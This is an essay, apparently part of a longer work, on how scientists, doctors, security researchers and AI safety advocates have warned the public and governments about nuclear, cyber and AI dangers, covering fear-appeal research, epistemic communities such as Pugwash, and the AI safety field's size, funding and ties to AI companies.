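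The best survey of the public attitudes the scientists faced comes from in-depth interviews in June and August 1946, which Eberhart (1947) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Some 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb, and few doubted its power. Yet half said they were not worried about it at all, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Of those who were not worried, just one in seven said this was because the bomb posed no threat. Most of the others accepted the danger but gave reasons that could apply to any distant problem: they were busy, they could do nothing about it, or the government and the scientists would deal with it. Some even found comfort in the bomb's power, reasoning that nobody would dare to start a war or that they would die too quickly to notice.

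The interviews found little support for international control. A third of the people could not say even roughly what the United Nations was for. Those who could were overwhelmingly against giving it control of the bomb, and most understood the idea as handing the secret to foreigners. Many had just said that other countries would soon be able to make a bomb anyway. They accepted the scientists' facts but did not conclude, as the scientists did, that international control was needed. Yet in another 1946 poll, by Gallup, 52% favoured national disarmament and an international police force, with 24% opposed. Eberhart explains this kind of contrast by saying that people supported cooperation in principle but judged particular proposals by what the United States would give up.

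Neither survey can show what effect the broadcasts had. Eberhart's interviewers had finished or nearly finished when the spots went on air. The radio campaign probably did not frighten people into passivity, since the results show that so many were already passive. The scientists had also been publishing and lecturing for a year by then, which had made the bomb famous but had not made international control popular.

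Melillo calls the campaign the scientists' best hope of pressing Truman to keep negotiating with the Soviet Union, and believes that a better campaign might have helped to prevent the arms race. That seems to overstate what advertising could do, because the Soviet government had its own reasons for rejecting the American plan, and American radio audiences could not have changed them. Within a few years, according to Meyer, people in the West feared the Soviet Union more than they feared nuclear war.

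### What experiments show about fear

Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly ones urging people to look after their health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler et al., 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended, so a typical person in the frightened group would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group. This effect is modest but useful for a campaign that reaches millions.

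They also tested two versions of the idea that a frightening message needs to offer a workable action. In the strong version, a message without one backfires and leaves people less willing to act than before. In the weak version, it only works less well. The evidence supported only the weak version. Messages worked better when they told people they could carry out the recommended action or that the action would help, but the analysis identified no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired. It also didn't support the old belief that very frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones.

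Individual experiments vary a great deal around these averages, so the pooled result deserves more weight than any one of them. In an experiment on smokers by Wong and Cappella (2009), with nearly 280 people in each comparison, a threatening message that said little about efficacy had no effect on intentions (−0.01), while one that stressed efficacy had a large effect (0.81). In an experiment on exercise by Wurtele and Maddux (1987), the effect was bigger without any efficacy message (1.42) than with one about both the person's ability and the action's results (1.22), though each comparison involved only 40 people.

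It is less clear that the result carries over to nuclear war or AI. A smoker who quits lowers their own risk of cancer whatever other smokers do, but writing to a senator lowers the risk of nuclear war only if many other people write too and the senator then persuades a government. Efficacy in politics therefore includes the belief that other people will act. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear works better when the message recommends a single action, such as getting a vaccination, than when it recommends repeated action, which movements usually need.

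One small experiment came closer to the scientists' problem. In 1965 F. A. Powell tried to build support for community fallout shelters by describing a nuclear threat to the listeners, to their families or to the nation. According to figures from Tannenbaum and colleagues, the threat to the family moved attitudes strongly towards the recommendation (0.84), the threat to the listener moved them away from it (−0.52), and the threat to the nation had almost no effect (0.01). With fewer than 30 people in each comparison, these differences could easily be chance. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a message becomes more persuasive when it describes more possible victims.

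### Had activists numbed their audience?

By the mid-1980s some disarmament campaigners thought they had overdone the horror. Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician and the best-known speaker in the physicians' movement, described in detail what a nuclear warhead would do to whichever town she was speaking in. Insiders called the speech the "bombing run". She recruited thousands of activists with it, but one evening somebody interrupted her to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

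Drawing on such experiences, the risk communication specialist Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Scared stiff* (1986) that most Americans had suppressed a fear of nuclear war they could not live with. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called this condition psychic numbing. Sandman and Valenti thought more horror would make people suppress the fear harder, and recommended anger, love, hope and action instead. They said the first action should be easy, public and effective enough to feel worthwhile, such as signing a petition, because people who have taken a small step look for reasons to justify it and become more willing to take a larger one.

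They acknowledged that existing research weakened their case, because it suggested that more frightening messages persuade better. They replied that experimenters had been trying to make calm people, usually students, care about teeth or seat belts, and that for ethical reasons almost nobody had tried to frighten people who were already terrified. A frightening message may move a calm person to act but be no use to someone who is already terrified. The 2015 meta-analysis does not refute this, because it too depends on the experiments that researchers have been willing to run.

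The surveys do not fit this argument well. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies from 1945 onwards. Americans expected a nuclear war to destroy everything and did not expect to survive it. In one Pittsburgh sample, people put the chance of such a war in their lifetime at about one in three. When an interviewer asked, they said it frightened them, and 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms. But they seldom thought about the subject, and almost none of them did anything about it. Fiske did not think hidden terror was needed to explain this. Most people do little in politics beyond voting, and they did not believe that anything they did would affect the risk of war, which made their inaction reasonable if they were right.

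Fiske suspected that psychologists and activists were projecting their own alarm onto everyone else. She conceded that no one had yet done the right study, which would use in-depth interviews with a representative sample. Eberhart's interviews from 1946 come fairly close, and they support Fiske's view. People gave the same explanations then, long before films and lectures could have numbed them.

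The activists shared most of the public's opinions about nuclear weapons, but they thought about them far more often and believed that citizens could prevent a war. A third group, the survivalists, also expected a war. They believed that nobody could prevent it but that they could live through it, so they built shelters and stored food. Fear of the same event led the activists to political work and the survivalists to private preparation, depending on which action each group thought would help.

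In November 1983 a television film, *The Day After*, showed millions of Americans the aftermath of a nuclear attack. Researchers ran dozens of studies of it. Viewers' expectations became bleaker, and for a few weeks both viewers and non-viewers thought about nuclear war more often. Some people telephoned disarmament groups, mainly for information. But the studies repeatedly found no change in opinions about arms control or defence spending, or in people's belief that they could influence such things. Fiske points out that the film addressed neither policy nor what citizens might do. She advised pairing fear with an action that people think is effective and within their power. Sandman and Valenti recommended something similar, although she disagreed with them about what people were thinking and feeling.

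### Fear of the bomb and fear of other countries

Frightening people about a weapon can also make them want to have it. Eberhart's respondents widely distrusted the Soviet Union, and this was often their reason for wanting to keep the bomb secret. They thought the world was safe as long as only America had the bomb.

Disarmament groups still run into this. *A research-based guide to building a safer future* (2025), which the Nuclear Threat Initiative produced with the foundation Ploughshares, calls "Nukes keep us safe" the prevailing American view. In the guide, John Pope of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* says campaigners face the idea that the world is scary and dangerous and that nuclear weapons protect us. A message that makes other nuclear states sound more threatening can therefore strengthen the case for a bigger arsenal, even if its author meant the opposite.

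Starting in autumn 2023, the two organisations reviewed earlier work, held listening sessions with 40 people from 16 organisations, and then tested messages in surveys and focus groups. The biggest obstacle they describe is disbelief. Research for the Nuclear Threat Initiative in 2021 found that almost four in five people would rather have a world free of nuclear weapons, but only half could picture one. In the new focus groups, a message that opened with the goal of disarmament made most people sceptical, and some dismissed the speaker as naive.

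The guide therefore recommends starting with smaller steps and admitting the doubt, by saying that "even if we never get all the way to that goal," each step makes people safer. As evidence that progress is possible, it says that the number of nuclear weapons has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now, and it gives some of the credit to people who spoke up. This is Benford's vocabulary of efficacy, with a historical example instead of the hundredth monkey story. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that the approach raised people's interest in the issue, the priority they gave it and their likelihood of acting. However, campaigners ran the research to improve their own messages, and it is much easier to say in a survey that you would act than to act.

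### "Electronic Pearl Harbor"

The 1988 worm had been a nuisance that killed nobody, so computer security specialists who wanted to convey a greater danger had to borrow a disaster from elsewhere. In June 1991 the security consultant Winn Schwartau told a committee of the US House of Representatives that badly protected computer systems were "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen". Officials repeated the phrase for decades. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then secretary of defense, gave the best-known version in a speech in New York. He described attackers derailing trains full of lethal chemicals, contaminating the water supply of large cities and shutting down the power grid across much of the country.

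No attack of that kind has struck the United States. The closest examples elsewhere were much smaller or caused a different kind of damage. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for a few hours. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. Most harm has come from theft, spying and extortion, spread over a huge number of separate incidents. Schwartau was right that poor security would be very expensive, but the image of a single surprise attack was misleading about how the losses would occur.

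The comparison to Pearl Harbor also suggested who should be in charge, because the natural response to an attack by a foreign enemy is a stronger military. If people had thought of insecure software mainly as a defective product, like a car with bad brakes, they would have looked first to the manufacturers and to consumer law. In March 2009 Rod Beckstrom, who ran a civilian cybersecurity centre in the Department of Homeland Security, resigned in protest at the dominance of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service. A few months later the Pentagon ordered the creation of Cyber Command, with the NSA's director at its head.

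The metaphor was one reason for this. Another was that intruders had got into classified military networks in 2008, and the Pentagon would have wanted a response whatever anyone called the threat. But choosing an intelligence agency had a drawback, because such agencies exploit software flaws as well as defending against them. In May 2017 the WannaCry program disrupted British hospitals using an attack tool that Microsoft said had been stolen from the NSA. NotPetya used the same tool a month later.

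Sean Lawson, a communication scholar, objected more broadly in *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013). Research on blackouts, wartime bombing and natural disasters shows that people usually cope and help one another, whereas doom scenarios assume panic and collapse. He argued that such scenarios favour central, military control rather than local repair and systems that can recover quickly. Speakers who used this rhetoric also did not always get what they wanted. Panetta used his speech to urge Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill that gave civilian agencies a large role, but the Senate blocked it the following month.

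### Extinction and present harms in messages about AI

People who warn about AI disagree over which danger to describe. Some speak of human extinction. Others think this distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs. If they are right, people who hear about extinction will care less about those harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the University of Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some read about its immediate harms and others about its benefits. The first set of headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. In every condition, people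 worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against crowding out in readers' minds, at least in the short run. But an experiment on individual readers cannot show whether crowding out happens on a newspaper's front page, in a foundation's budget or on a legislature's calendar, where room is more limited. The critics could still be right about editors or members of Congress, even if they are wrong about the public.

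The experiments also don't solve the older problem that more concern does not necessarily lead to more action. The voters in Jain's poll who thought extinction likely but did not make AI a priority would learn little from another message about severity. They resemble the Americans of 1946 who knew that the bomb could destroy cities and let the government worry about it. Messages about severity are more useful for people who have never considered that AI might cause a catastrophe. For those who have, a campaign would probably do better to explain what could be done and why it might work.

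### One warning, written four ways

Suppose a group wants to say that companies may soon build AI systems they cannot control, and that the law should require independent safety tests before release. Its message would depend on which of Benford's vocabularies it used.

| Vocabulary | The warning | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | "An AI system that escapes human control could kill most of the people on Earth." | Explains why this is worse than an ordinary product fault, and raises concern about catastrophe | Readers feel helpless, or leave the matter to experts |
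| Urgency | "Companies could build such a system within a few years. A testing law may take just as long to pass." | Gives a reason to act before there is proof | If the date passes quietly, the warning looks like a false alarm; if the date is too close, a law looks pointless |
| Efficacy | "Drug companies have to test a medicine before they sell it. Ask your senators this week to require the same of AI companies." | Offers a precedent and a single task that anyone can do | Promises too much if the tests are weak or the bill has no chance; may make the danger sound routine |
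| Propriety | "Our children will have to live with these systems. Those of us who understand the danger owe it to them to speak up." | Holds up even when success looks unlikely, so it can keep volunteers going | Sounds like a scolding to people who don't yet share the concern; can keep a group loyal to a tactic that isn't working |

The severity version is the easiest to write and the most likely to be quoted, but on its own it repeats the mistake of the 1946 broadcasts. The efficacy version alone would be puzzling, because people don't call their senators about a danger they haven't heard of. A workable message might read: "AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than any human expert, and they do not yet know how to keep such systems under control. If they fail, a great many people could die. We already make drug companies test their products before selling them. Ask your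 senators to support the same rule for AI." It gives one sentence to severity and two to the remedy, and it includes no date that could later prove wrong.

The wording also leaves out any foreign rival. Adding that China might build the dangerous system first would make some legislators listen more closely. But a reader who is mainly afraid of China may decide that American companies should hurry and that a testing law would slow them down.

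## Recruiting experts and keeping them

Officials who cannot judge the science behind a warning will ask people who can. Szilard and Berg each started with a handful of colleagues, and a group that small can raise an alarm but cannot advise governments for twenty years. To last, it has to recruit new members, pay them or let them earn a living elsewhere, and support them when they offend powerful people.

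Political scientists call a successful body of this kind an epistemic community. In *Introduction* (*International Organization*, 1992), Haas defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from several disciplines, but they share four things: values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, tests for what counts as good evidence, and a policy project. Members of most professions share only the tests. A pressure group may share the values and the project without a special claim to knowledge. A safety community is wider than an epistemic community because it includes funders and campaigners whom ministers would not consult on technical points.

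Haas traces the influence of such experts to uncertainty. A government facing a new problem often doesn't know what its own interests are, so whoever explains the problem also helps to decide what the government wants. If the experts then get posts in ministries and international bodies, their views can continue to shape policy after the initial uncertainty has passed. But Haas expects the balance of power between states to limit the experts' influence. One case in the special issue, on economists after the Second World War, also suggests that experts could reach agreement only on matters well away from political fights, and nuclear weapons were always close to such fights.

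### The wartime laboratories

The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had already gathered the physicists in a few places, and Hiroshima gave them a reason to talk about their secret work. Discussion began early in Chicago because, as The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* explains, the main work had moved to other sites by 1943. This left the Chicago scientists with time to argue about how their government should use the bomb and who should control it afterwards. They formed an association, as did scientists at the other sites, and in November 1945 the groups joined to create the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. By early 1946 its Washington headquarters was coordinating local groups that had formed at universities and laboratories around the country.

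By 1948 the Federation of American Scientists had nearly 2,500 members, according to its *Our History*. The encyclopedia entry *Federation of American Scientists* puts the wider scientists' movement at roughly 3,000 people and says that about 90% of the Manhattan Project's scientists supported the Federation's mission, though supporting a mission takes much less commitment than joining an organisation. Some senior figures, including Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, also discouraged their staff from joining. Lawrence disliked scientists organising for purposes outside science.

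A movement can recruit a whole generation of experts in a few months through a shared workplace, but it can't reach the next generation that way. Students who arrived after 1946 had not helped build the bomb and felt no special responsibility for it. They also entered a profession in which the government paid for most nuclear research and decided who could do it.

### What dissent cost the physicists

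The Federation achieved its main success, civilian control of atomic energy under the 1946 Act, just before it came under attack. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which hunted for Communists in public life, targeted the organisation and several of its members. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe allegations of Communist sympathies made through selective leaks and well-publicised hearings. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Early FAS and the FBI* recounts how the FBI compiled a stack of folders on the Federation, which the historian Jessica Wang and others later obtained through freedom of information requests.

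*Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* (Wang, 2001) describes the House committee's attack on Condon, which began on 1 March 1948, as the most public political attack on a scientist in the Cold War up to that point. Condon directed the National Bureau of Standards and had advised the senators who wrote the 1946 Act. The committee called him one of the weakest links in atomic security. Much of its case rested on his membership of the American-Soviet Science Society, formed during the war to encourage scientific cooperation between the two allies. *Immunology and Culture*, a history of the American Association of Immunologists, reports that the association's council passed a resolution deploring the accusations two weeks later, and that four sister societies also protested. Condon kept winning his clearance cases, but investigators kept reopening them, and in 1954 he gave up and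 left his job in industry.

That spring a board of the Atomic Energy Commission spent nearly four weeks hearing the case against Oppenheimer. It found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his security clearance, partly because he had shown too little enthusiasm for building the hydrogen bomb. In June the commission agreed by four votes to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The US government annulled the commission's decision in December 2022, more than half a century after his death.

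Oppenheimer kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but younger people had less to fall back on. Aidinoff and Kaiser write that in the decade after the war, domestic anti-communism affected a disproportionate number of younger nuclear physicists, more than members of any other academic discipline. Some laboratories demanded a clearance even for unclassified research. Lawyers for the accused often could not see the evidence, because it was secret. David Lilienthal, who chaired the commission until 1950, complained in his diary about the "derogatory information" that investigators solemnly reported, such as that a scientist had once given money to defend the Scottsboro boys, black teenagers falsely accused of rape in Alabama, or that he believed in the international control of atomic energy. International control had been official American policy in 1946,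 and it was the Federation's central aim.

No one can say how many physicists kept quiet as a result. Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a review of Wang's book on the period, adds loyalty oaths and refused visas to the pressures they faced. According to the review, Wang believes none of this was inevitable, because scientists' organisations had real influence just after the war. The pressure probably changed who could speak as well as how many did. Physicists with a clearance could still argue with generals in private, but those who lost theirs also lost access to the information that made officials listen.

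### How strategists and scientists invented arms control

The experts who shaped nuclear policy from the mid-1950s mostly worked for the government or advised it. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) argues that they formed an epistemic community whose main product was the idea of arms control. Earlier campaigners had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons or hand them to an international body. The new group wanted two hostile states to keep their weapons but arrange them so that neither would have a reason to strike first.

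Much of the reasoning began at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation then funded mainly by the US Air Force. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician there, studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. A country with vulnerable bombers has to launch them at the first sign of trouble or risk losing them. Its opponent knows this, so it also has a reason to strike early. Both sides are safer if each has weapons that would survive an attack, because neither then gains by striking first. A country can therefore benefit when its enemy's missiles are secure. According to Adler, most American officers found this conclusion odd.

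Physicists reached a similar position by another path. Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was staff director of a 1957 government study of how to protect Americans in a nuclear war. He concluded from it that no defence could prevent enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union tried to match American efforts. He then joined the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Eisenhower set up after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Adler notes that experience in a wartime laboratory, or an apprenticeship at one of the military's summer studies, was a useful qualification for such posts. In 1960 economists, physicists and lawyers met for a summer study near Boston, and within a year the main books on arms control had appeared.

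Adler describes these people as several factions that shared some common ground against their rivals, including strategists who thought a nuclear war could be fought and won. Some of the scientists preferred complete disarmament but accepted arms control as a temporary measure. The peace movement wanted something very different but still helped on occasion. Adler uses the case to ask how much coherence an epistemic community needs. It seems to need fairly little, provided that its members back the same next step.

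In Adler's account, what followed resembled natural selection. Experts produced several competing ideas, the American government picked one as its basis for negotiation, and that idea then spread to the Soviet Union and survived in a treaty. Its spread to the Soviet Union is the hardest part to explain. When Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, told the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in June 1967 that defences against missiles would speed up the arms race, Kosygin angrily rejected the argument. He thought defending one's own people was obviously moral. Five years later his government signed the treaty, which all but banned such defences.

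### Pugwash and the 1972 treaty

One channel was the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War met without officially representing their governments. Cyrus Eaton, a businessman with a house in the Canadian village of Pugwash, paid for the first conference, in July 1957, on the condition that it be held there. Eaton was friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, which gave anti-communists a reason to attack the conferences. The scientists disliked his love of publicity but needed his money, and when they finally dropped him, they struggled to replace his funding. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, reports that the American branch estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year and usually got by on about half that.

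At the Pugwash conferences, American scientists explained why missile defences were dangerous. If one side builds them, the other side's cheapest response is to build more warheads. In a crisis, defences also favour whichever side attacks first, because its defences then have to stop only a weakened retaliation. Rani (2022), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, tested the claim that this argument passed from American to Soviet scientists, then to Soviet leaders and into the treaty. She relied largely on research by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista.

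The evidence is best for the conversations between scientists. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of the year. Two Americans who met him before and after attributed the change to informal meetings in between. Soviet scientists could have read the same case in American journals, but there it was tied to American interests, and they had less reason to trust the writers.

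There is much less evidence that the scientists then persuaded their leaders. Several of them had access to Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, or to people he respected. The leadership also learned of a disagreement within the Soviet delegation at a 1967 conference, between a scientist who favoured limits and a military official who opposed them. But hardly any record survives of scientists putting the argument to leaders directly. Soviet officials later used the language of strategic stability, which could mean that they believed it or that they knew what Americans liked to hear. Rani thinks two explanations are about equally likely. In one, Soviet leaders still had hopes for missile defence, and the scientists' warnings were crucial in getting them to give it up. In the other, their technical advisers had already decided that missile defence wouldn't work, so the leaders gave up almost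 nothing by agreeing to a treaty.

Rani nevertheless treats the case as a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy. As one commenter on the study pointed out, that is a rather generous reading of roughly even odds. She also chose Pugwash because it looked like the most successful example available, so we can't tell from its record what such meetings usually achieve.

The American side was less tidy than Adler's abstract idea of selection suggests. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes a Nixon administration split between officials who wanted a stable balance and others who wanted American superiority. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, hoped to build twelve missile defence sites. The Senate approved money for the first phase in August 1969, but only after the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. Laird concluded that Congress would never pay for all twelve, and began to support strict limits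 to keep the Soviet Union from building defences that Congress would not fund at home. When senators later seemed more willing to pay, he tried to loosen the limits. The treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two sites, and its supporters in the Pentagon insisted on a withdrawal clause, which the United States used thirty years later.

So the treaty doesn't prove that either government had accepted the experts' theory. The scientists may have influenced it partly through the Senate. Hans Bethe, Wiesner and other former government advisers had argued publicly against missile defence, and some testified to senators before a vote so close that one person could have changed the result. The arms control community probably made the treaty more likely by having a detailed proposal ready when politicians on both sides wanted an agreement for their own reasons.

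The same network could do less when politics turned against it. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on American and Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, finds that many joint programmes faltered after a promising start, usually for reasons that others have attributed to high-level politics and changing national interests. In a 2019 article, the legal scholar Maas drew on the nuclear record to argue that organised communities of experts can effectively catalyse arms control for military AI. "Catalyse" is the right word, because such communities speed up agreements that governments were already able to reach.

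### Doctors

Doctors had some advantages over the physicists. Most earned their living from patients and hospitals, so they needed no clearance and had no defence contract to lose. The public trusted them, and since they had not built the weapon, few people suspected them of trying to excuse it. Preventing what they could not treat was also a normal part of their job.

Bernard Lown, a Boston cardiologist, and several colleagues founded Physicians for Social Responsibility in 1961. The next year they published articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about a hypothetical nuclear attack on Massachusetts. They estimated that the attack would leave about 1,700 injured people for every doctor still able to work. If each doctor worked twenty hours a day and gave every patient ten minutes, seeing all the injured once would take two weeks. They made no claims in the articles about Soviet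 intentions or the right number of missiles, subjects they knew no more about than anyone else.

The group faded after the 1963 test ban and had almost ceased to exist by the early 1970s. Helen Caldicott and others revived it at the end of that decade. One of its advertisements appeared in the *New England Journal* within days of the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, and doctors wrote in to join. By the mid-1980s the group had around 30,000 members, more than ten times as many as the Federation had in 1948.

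In December 1980 Lown and a Soviet cardiologist, Evgeni Chazov, founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which recruited well over 100,000 supporters in some forty countries and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Chazov treated Soviet leaders, including Brezhnev, which gave him access that Pugwash scientists had to work for. But his ties to the government were also a drawback. After the prize was announced, newspapers reported that he had signed a letter in 1973 denouncing Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, and several Western politicians objected to the award. Soviet doctors could join only with their government's permission, so Western critics had reason to doubt their independence.

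The doctors were a borderline case under Haas's definition of an epistemic community, because their unquestioned authority on burns and radiation sickness did not extend to whether a particular treaty would make war less likely. This made them better at recruiting and persuading than at negotiating.

### Computer scientists and the security trade

Computer scientists organised more loosely. In August 1985 the Association for Computing Machinery, their main professional society, started the RISKS forum, an online digest in which readers reported cases of computers endangering or failing people. Peter Neumann, a researcher at SRI International, chose and edited the contributions for decades. People could join just by reading, and a programmer could contribute by describing something that had gone wrong at work. The forum gave its readers a shared record of accidents and a common sense of what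 counts as evidence. It had no policy project, the last of Haas's four features.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility grew out of an electronic mailing list that employees of a Xerox laboratory started in 1981, and it opposed handing military decisions to computers. Its best moment came with the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. In June 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a $1,000-a-day position on an official panel on the system's computing. He argued that nobody could trust the software because nobody could test it under real conditions before an actual attack. Parnas was harder to dismiss because he was not a pacifist and had long consulted for the Navy. Members of the organisation made the same argument in debates and testimony around the country.

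The organisation never had more than a few thousand members. In the 1990s it turned to privacy and encryption, but specialised groups gradually took over those causes. It dissolved in 2013, though nobody had persecuted it. Its members had careers in a booming industry, and the organisation could offer them only unpaid evening work.

Security researchers, by contrast, became a profession. In the early 1990s, people who found software flaws had often done so without permission and had few good options afterwards. They could report a flaw to CERT, the emergency response team set up after the 1988 worm, but its staff kept the details secret until the manufacturer fixed it, which might take years or never happen. From 1993, many researchers published full details on a mailing list, Bugtraq, to shame manufacturers into acting. Manufacturers complained that this helped criminals, and some went to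 court. When Michael Lynn resigned from his job in July 2005 to describe a flaw in Cisco's internet routers at a conference, Cisco and his former employer sued him within hours.

Deadlines resolved much of the quarrel. In 2000 CERT announced that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a fix existed. Google's team of flaw hunters later set a 90-day deadline. A deadline gives the manufacturer time to fix the flaw but leaves the final decision about publishing to the outsider. Payment spread more slowly. Netscape offered rewards for reported flaws in 1995, but few firms copied it. In 2009 three well-known researchers announced "no more free bugs". Google began paying for flaws in its browser the following year, and Microsoft in 2013. In 2016 even the Pentagon invited hackers to look for flaws. More than 1,400 signed up, and they found 138 genuine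 flaws for about $75,000 in rewards.

Researchers gained legal protection and a living, and the public got safer software. But companies pay bounties for defects they are willing to fix, not for proof that a product shouldn't exist or for the argument Parnas made. Experts who make such broader criticisms can risk their jobs, as Dan Geer did. Geer was chief technology officer of @stake, a security consultancy that had absorbed the L0pht, a group of hackers known for testifying to the Senate in 1998. In September 2003 he co-wrote a report arguing that the dominance of Microsoft's software was dangerous because a single flaw could bring down most of the world's computers. Microsoft was an @stake client, and Geer lost his job almost at once.

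### Is AI safety an epistemic community?

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four other researchers from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, studied AI safety as an epistemic community. They trace the field to overlapping groups interested in existential risk, longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They examined four ways the field produces knowledge and gains members: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

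They criticize how these fit together. A student reads a forum, takes advice from a career service that shares the forum's outlook, and gets a grant from a foundation whose staff read the forum too. The student's papers then appear on the forum, where they inform forecasts of how dangerous AI will be, and the forecasts help the foundation decide what to fund. Even if each step is honest, a mistake that everyone shares could survive all of them, because nobody in the circle has a reason to look for it. Money can also make a small circle look large. The study describes how Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune strengthened the community in 2022, through a fund that collapsed the same year with his exchange, FTX.

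Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that these researchers built an intellectual world outside universities, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost them some of its strengths. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, which draws on the study, traces the worry about machines escaping control to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and notes that this worry places the danger in the machines themselves rather than in how people use them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that the field's own researchers and organisations often talk as though it were narrower than its simplest definition, which would include anyone whose research aims to reduce harm from AI. This usage leaves out many people who work on discrimination or surveillance and who might otherwise be allies.

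A defender of AI safety can reply that much of this is true of any young science. Haas's definition of an epistemic community requires shared values and shared tests of evidence, so finding them in AI safety is not in itself a fault. The strategists who invented arms control were right about some important things, even though they moved between RAND, MIT and the White House, read one another's drafts and, at RAND, were funded largely by the Air Force.

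A better reply to the charge that the community is a closed sect is that it sometimes pays people to argue against its views. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, ran an essay contest to test its own views on AI risk. The two top prizes went to an essay arguing that interest rates showed no sign that investors expected powerful AI soon, and to one attacking a popular argument that AI systems would suddenly escape control. Open Philanthropy still chose the judges, so the contest was a weaker test than independent review.

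Survey evidence suggests that worry about AI extends beyond one circle. In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, most of whom had no connection with the safety forums. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI's long-run effects would be extremely bad, at the level of human extinction. But specialists were more worried than generalists with excellent forecasting records when the Forecasting Research Institute had the two groups argue for months in 2022. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 3%, the generalists' was 0.38%, and neither group moved the other much. People who choose to study a danger tend to be those who already thought it large, and this is true of AI safety whether or not its arguments are sound.

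### How many people, and who pays them

In September 2025 the researcher Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, 600 on technical research and 500 on policy and other work. His figure for 2022 was 400. If the field kept growing at that pace, it would have about 1,600 people in late 2026. His estimates mostly count staff at organisations that say they work on AI safety, so they miss academics who do similar research under another name. On the broader definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss, the field is several times larger.

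Even the low figure means more full-time effort than the atomic scientists ever had, since nearly all of the Federation's 2,500 members had other jobs. Today's recruits often come through fellowships that pair them with an established researcher for a few months. *Now what? Why field builders need more skin in the game*, an essay by an insider, warns of a pyramid scheme in which anyone who brings in two new people seems to have doubled their impact, but nobody is left to do the research if every recruit reasons this way.

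A large share of technical AI safety researchers work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which build the systems the researchers worry about. They have good reasons to take these jobs, which give them early access to the most capable models and the computing power to experiment on them. They can also raise problems with the people about to release a product. Outsiders who want to study an unreleased model need the company's permission and usually accept some limits on what they may publish. They have nothing like the 90-day disclosure deadline that security researchers won.

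But an employer that provides the access can also withdraw it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Reporters discovered that departing employees had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms once they became public.

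Donors are also tied to the companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the main private funders of AI safety research, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. FTX put $500 million into the company the following year. An organisation that wants to criticise Anthropic harshly has fewer potential funders than one that wants to criticise a car maker, although such donors may have invested because they cared about safety.

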